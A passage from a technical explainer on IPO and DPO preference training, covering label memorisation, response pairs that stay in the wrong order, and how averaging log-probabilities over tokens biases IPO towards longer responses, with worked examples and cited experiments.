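| Stopped when the average is 99% fitted | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Trained to convergence | 5 | −5 | 0.99 |

At the early stop, the policy is close to the population target everywhere. At convergence, it has memorised all 100 labels but is still close to the target on a new prompt, where no b_i has been trained. A model can therefore reach the full margin on its training pairs and have graded preferences elsewhere, so margins measured only on training pairs can be misleading.

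Real networks don't divide their parameters so neatly, and a new prompt may resemble one memorised prompt much more than the rest. But the example suggests a way to check a run. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, TRL logs the average of β·h(winner, loser) as "rewards/margins". If the log-ratios are sums over tokens, this average is 0.5 for a model that has memorised every comparison. At the population optimum for isolated pairs, it is 2(p − ½)², which is 0.02 for 60–40 pairs and 0.125 for 75–25 pairs. A value near 0.5 on training pairs and a much lower value on held-out pairs would suggest that the model has memorised labels.

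Language models overfit preference data quickly, at least with DPO. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, most training runs of GPT-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF had their lowest validation loss after the first of five passes. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss therefore usually meant stopping early.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

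IPO can fit a label perfectly and still leave the losing response more probable than the winner. Training to zero loss adds only the margin to the winner's log-odds over the loser. The same paper proves that the loser therefore remains more probable whenever the reference policy favours it by more than that margin.

If the reference policy favours the loser by less than the margin, the order does change, but sometimes only late in training. At β = 0.1, the loss on a pair starts at 25. When the reference policy favours the loser by 4 nats, the winner becomes more likely than the loser only once the loss has fallen to 1. The loss on such a pair can therefore fall by 90% before the order changes.

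The paper's measurements suggest such gaps are common and can be very large. The paper tested 14 open models on HH-RLHF, some of them already trained on preferences. The models gave the recorded winner a higher probability than the loser in only 45.5% to 46.7% of test pairs. In one training pair, the winner is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN service and the loser is "You're welcome." Pythia's reference policy gives the loser a log-probability 458 nats higher than the winner's, so IPO could reverse the order only with β below about 0.0011.

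DPO didn't reverse it either. After training, the DPO loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three runs, up from 0.69 at the start, so in at least one run the model had moved towards the loser. More generally, when the Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were originally in the wrong order. These figures describe reference policies and DPO, so they show how large the gap can be when IPO training starts, but not how much of it IPO closes.

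Length causes much of the problem because every additional token lowers a response's total probability. When the paper divided log-probabilities by length, the same models ranked 49.5% to 52.9% of the test pairs correctly. Having only one label per pair also limits the score. If raters split 75–25 on every pair, a model that always ranked the majority's choice first would match only 75% of the labels.

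For IPO, the paper suggests either one margin large enough to overcome the reference policy's bias on every pair, or a separate margin for each pair that depends on this bias. Separate margins could correct the order, but they would cancel the reference policy's preference, which the KL penalty is meant to preserve. In the VPN example, the model would have to make one particular paragraph more likely than "You're welcome."

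It is also doubtful that more accurate ranking means better answers. In the paper's DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

The theory so far sums log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. The older TRL documentation from Hugging Face says that IPO averages them "as per the paper". But in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024), Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, including Azar, write that the IPO paper tested only small problems without language models and didn't discuss averaging. They also confirm that Hugging Face's code averaged the log-probabilities at the time.

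Hugging Face's current documentation no longer specifies which version IPO uses. It mentions dividing by the number of tokens only for a different loss, so users have to check the code of the release they have installed.

The difference changes what IPO converges to. Let |y| be the number of tokens in y, and let u(y) = s(y)/|y| be the average log-ratio per token. The averaged loss is

( u(winner) − u(loser) − 1/(2β) )².

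This is the same regression as before with u in place of s. Under independent sampling its solution is therefore u(y) = P(y≻μ)/β + C for some constant C, and multiplying by the length gives

s(y) = |y|·( P(y≻μ)/β + C ).

In ordinary IPO, the constant cancels when any two responses are compared. Here the constant, C, is multiplied by the response's length, so it cancels only between responses of equal length. Only one value of C makes the probabilities sum to one, because raising C raises every probability.

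Writing w₀ for −β·C makes the result easier to interpret:

s(y) = |y|·( P(y≻μ) − w₀ ) / β.

A response gains probability if its win rate is above w₀ and loses probability if it is below, and the change in log-probability is proportional to the response's length. This is the win-rate tilt only if all responses have the same length L, and the coefficient is then β/L.

For example, suppose there are two good responses, of 20 and 40 tokens, and a bad response of 20 tokens. Raters split evenly between the good ones and prefer each to the bad one 80% of the time. Under uniform μ, the win rates are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The table uses a β of 0.05 for the sum and 1 for the average, so that both versions separate the short good response from the bad one by 6 nats relative to the reference policy.

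| Policy | Good, 20 tokens | Good, 40 tokens | Bad, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| IPO with sums, β = 0.05 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| IPO with averages, β = 1 | 9.4% | 88.3% | 2.3% |

Raters have no preference between the two good responses, and ordinary IPO keeps them equally likely. With averaging, the longer response becomes more than nine times as likely as the shorter.

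Grinsztajn and colleagues derive the same dependence on length for a general reward and present it as a deliberate design. They define a normalised policy that gives each response a probability proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Their method normalises the reference policy, tilts it by the exponential of the reward over β, and then reverses the normalisation. With the win rate as the reward, the averaged loss produces a win-rate tilt of the normalised policy. The model generates text from the ordinary policy, however, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that it is unclear how to sample from the normalised one.

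One experiment compared IPO using sums over tokens with IPO using averages over tokens. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Reddit summaries for two passes over the data. A reward model chose the winner of each training pair and also scored the results. The best β was 0.01 for sums and 0.3 for averages. These values, from the paper's appendix, give a ratio of thirty, although the main text puts it at ten. The formulas predict a ratio close to the length of a typical response, and the generated summaries were a few dozen tokens long. The best margins were also similar. A β of 0.01 gives 50 nats per summary, while 0.3 gives 1.7 nats per token, or 67 nats for two summaries of 40 tokens each.

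DPO's best β was ten times IPO's in both versions. It was predicted to be larger, but by a factor of four. The tested values were about a factor of three apart, so the experiment can't distinguish four from ten with much confidence.

A margin of 50 nats is ten times the margin at TRL's default β of 0.1, and the noise that a memorised label would leave is also ten times as large. The experiment measured the reward and length of generated summaries, which can't be used to work out how much of that margin the model reached.

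With averaging, rewards rose more slowly than without it, then were higher for a while before settling at a similar level. During the first one and a half passes, the averaged versions got higher rewards than the ordinary ones for summaries of the same length. Later, their summaries became longer than the ordinary versions', and some ended in endless punctuation. The dependence on length may have contributed, since a summary whose win rate is above the threshold gains more if it is longer. But the ordinary versions also produced such endings, though less often, so averaging can't be the only cause.
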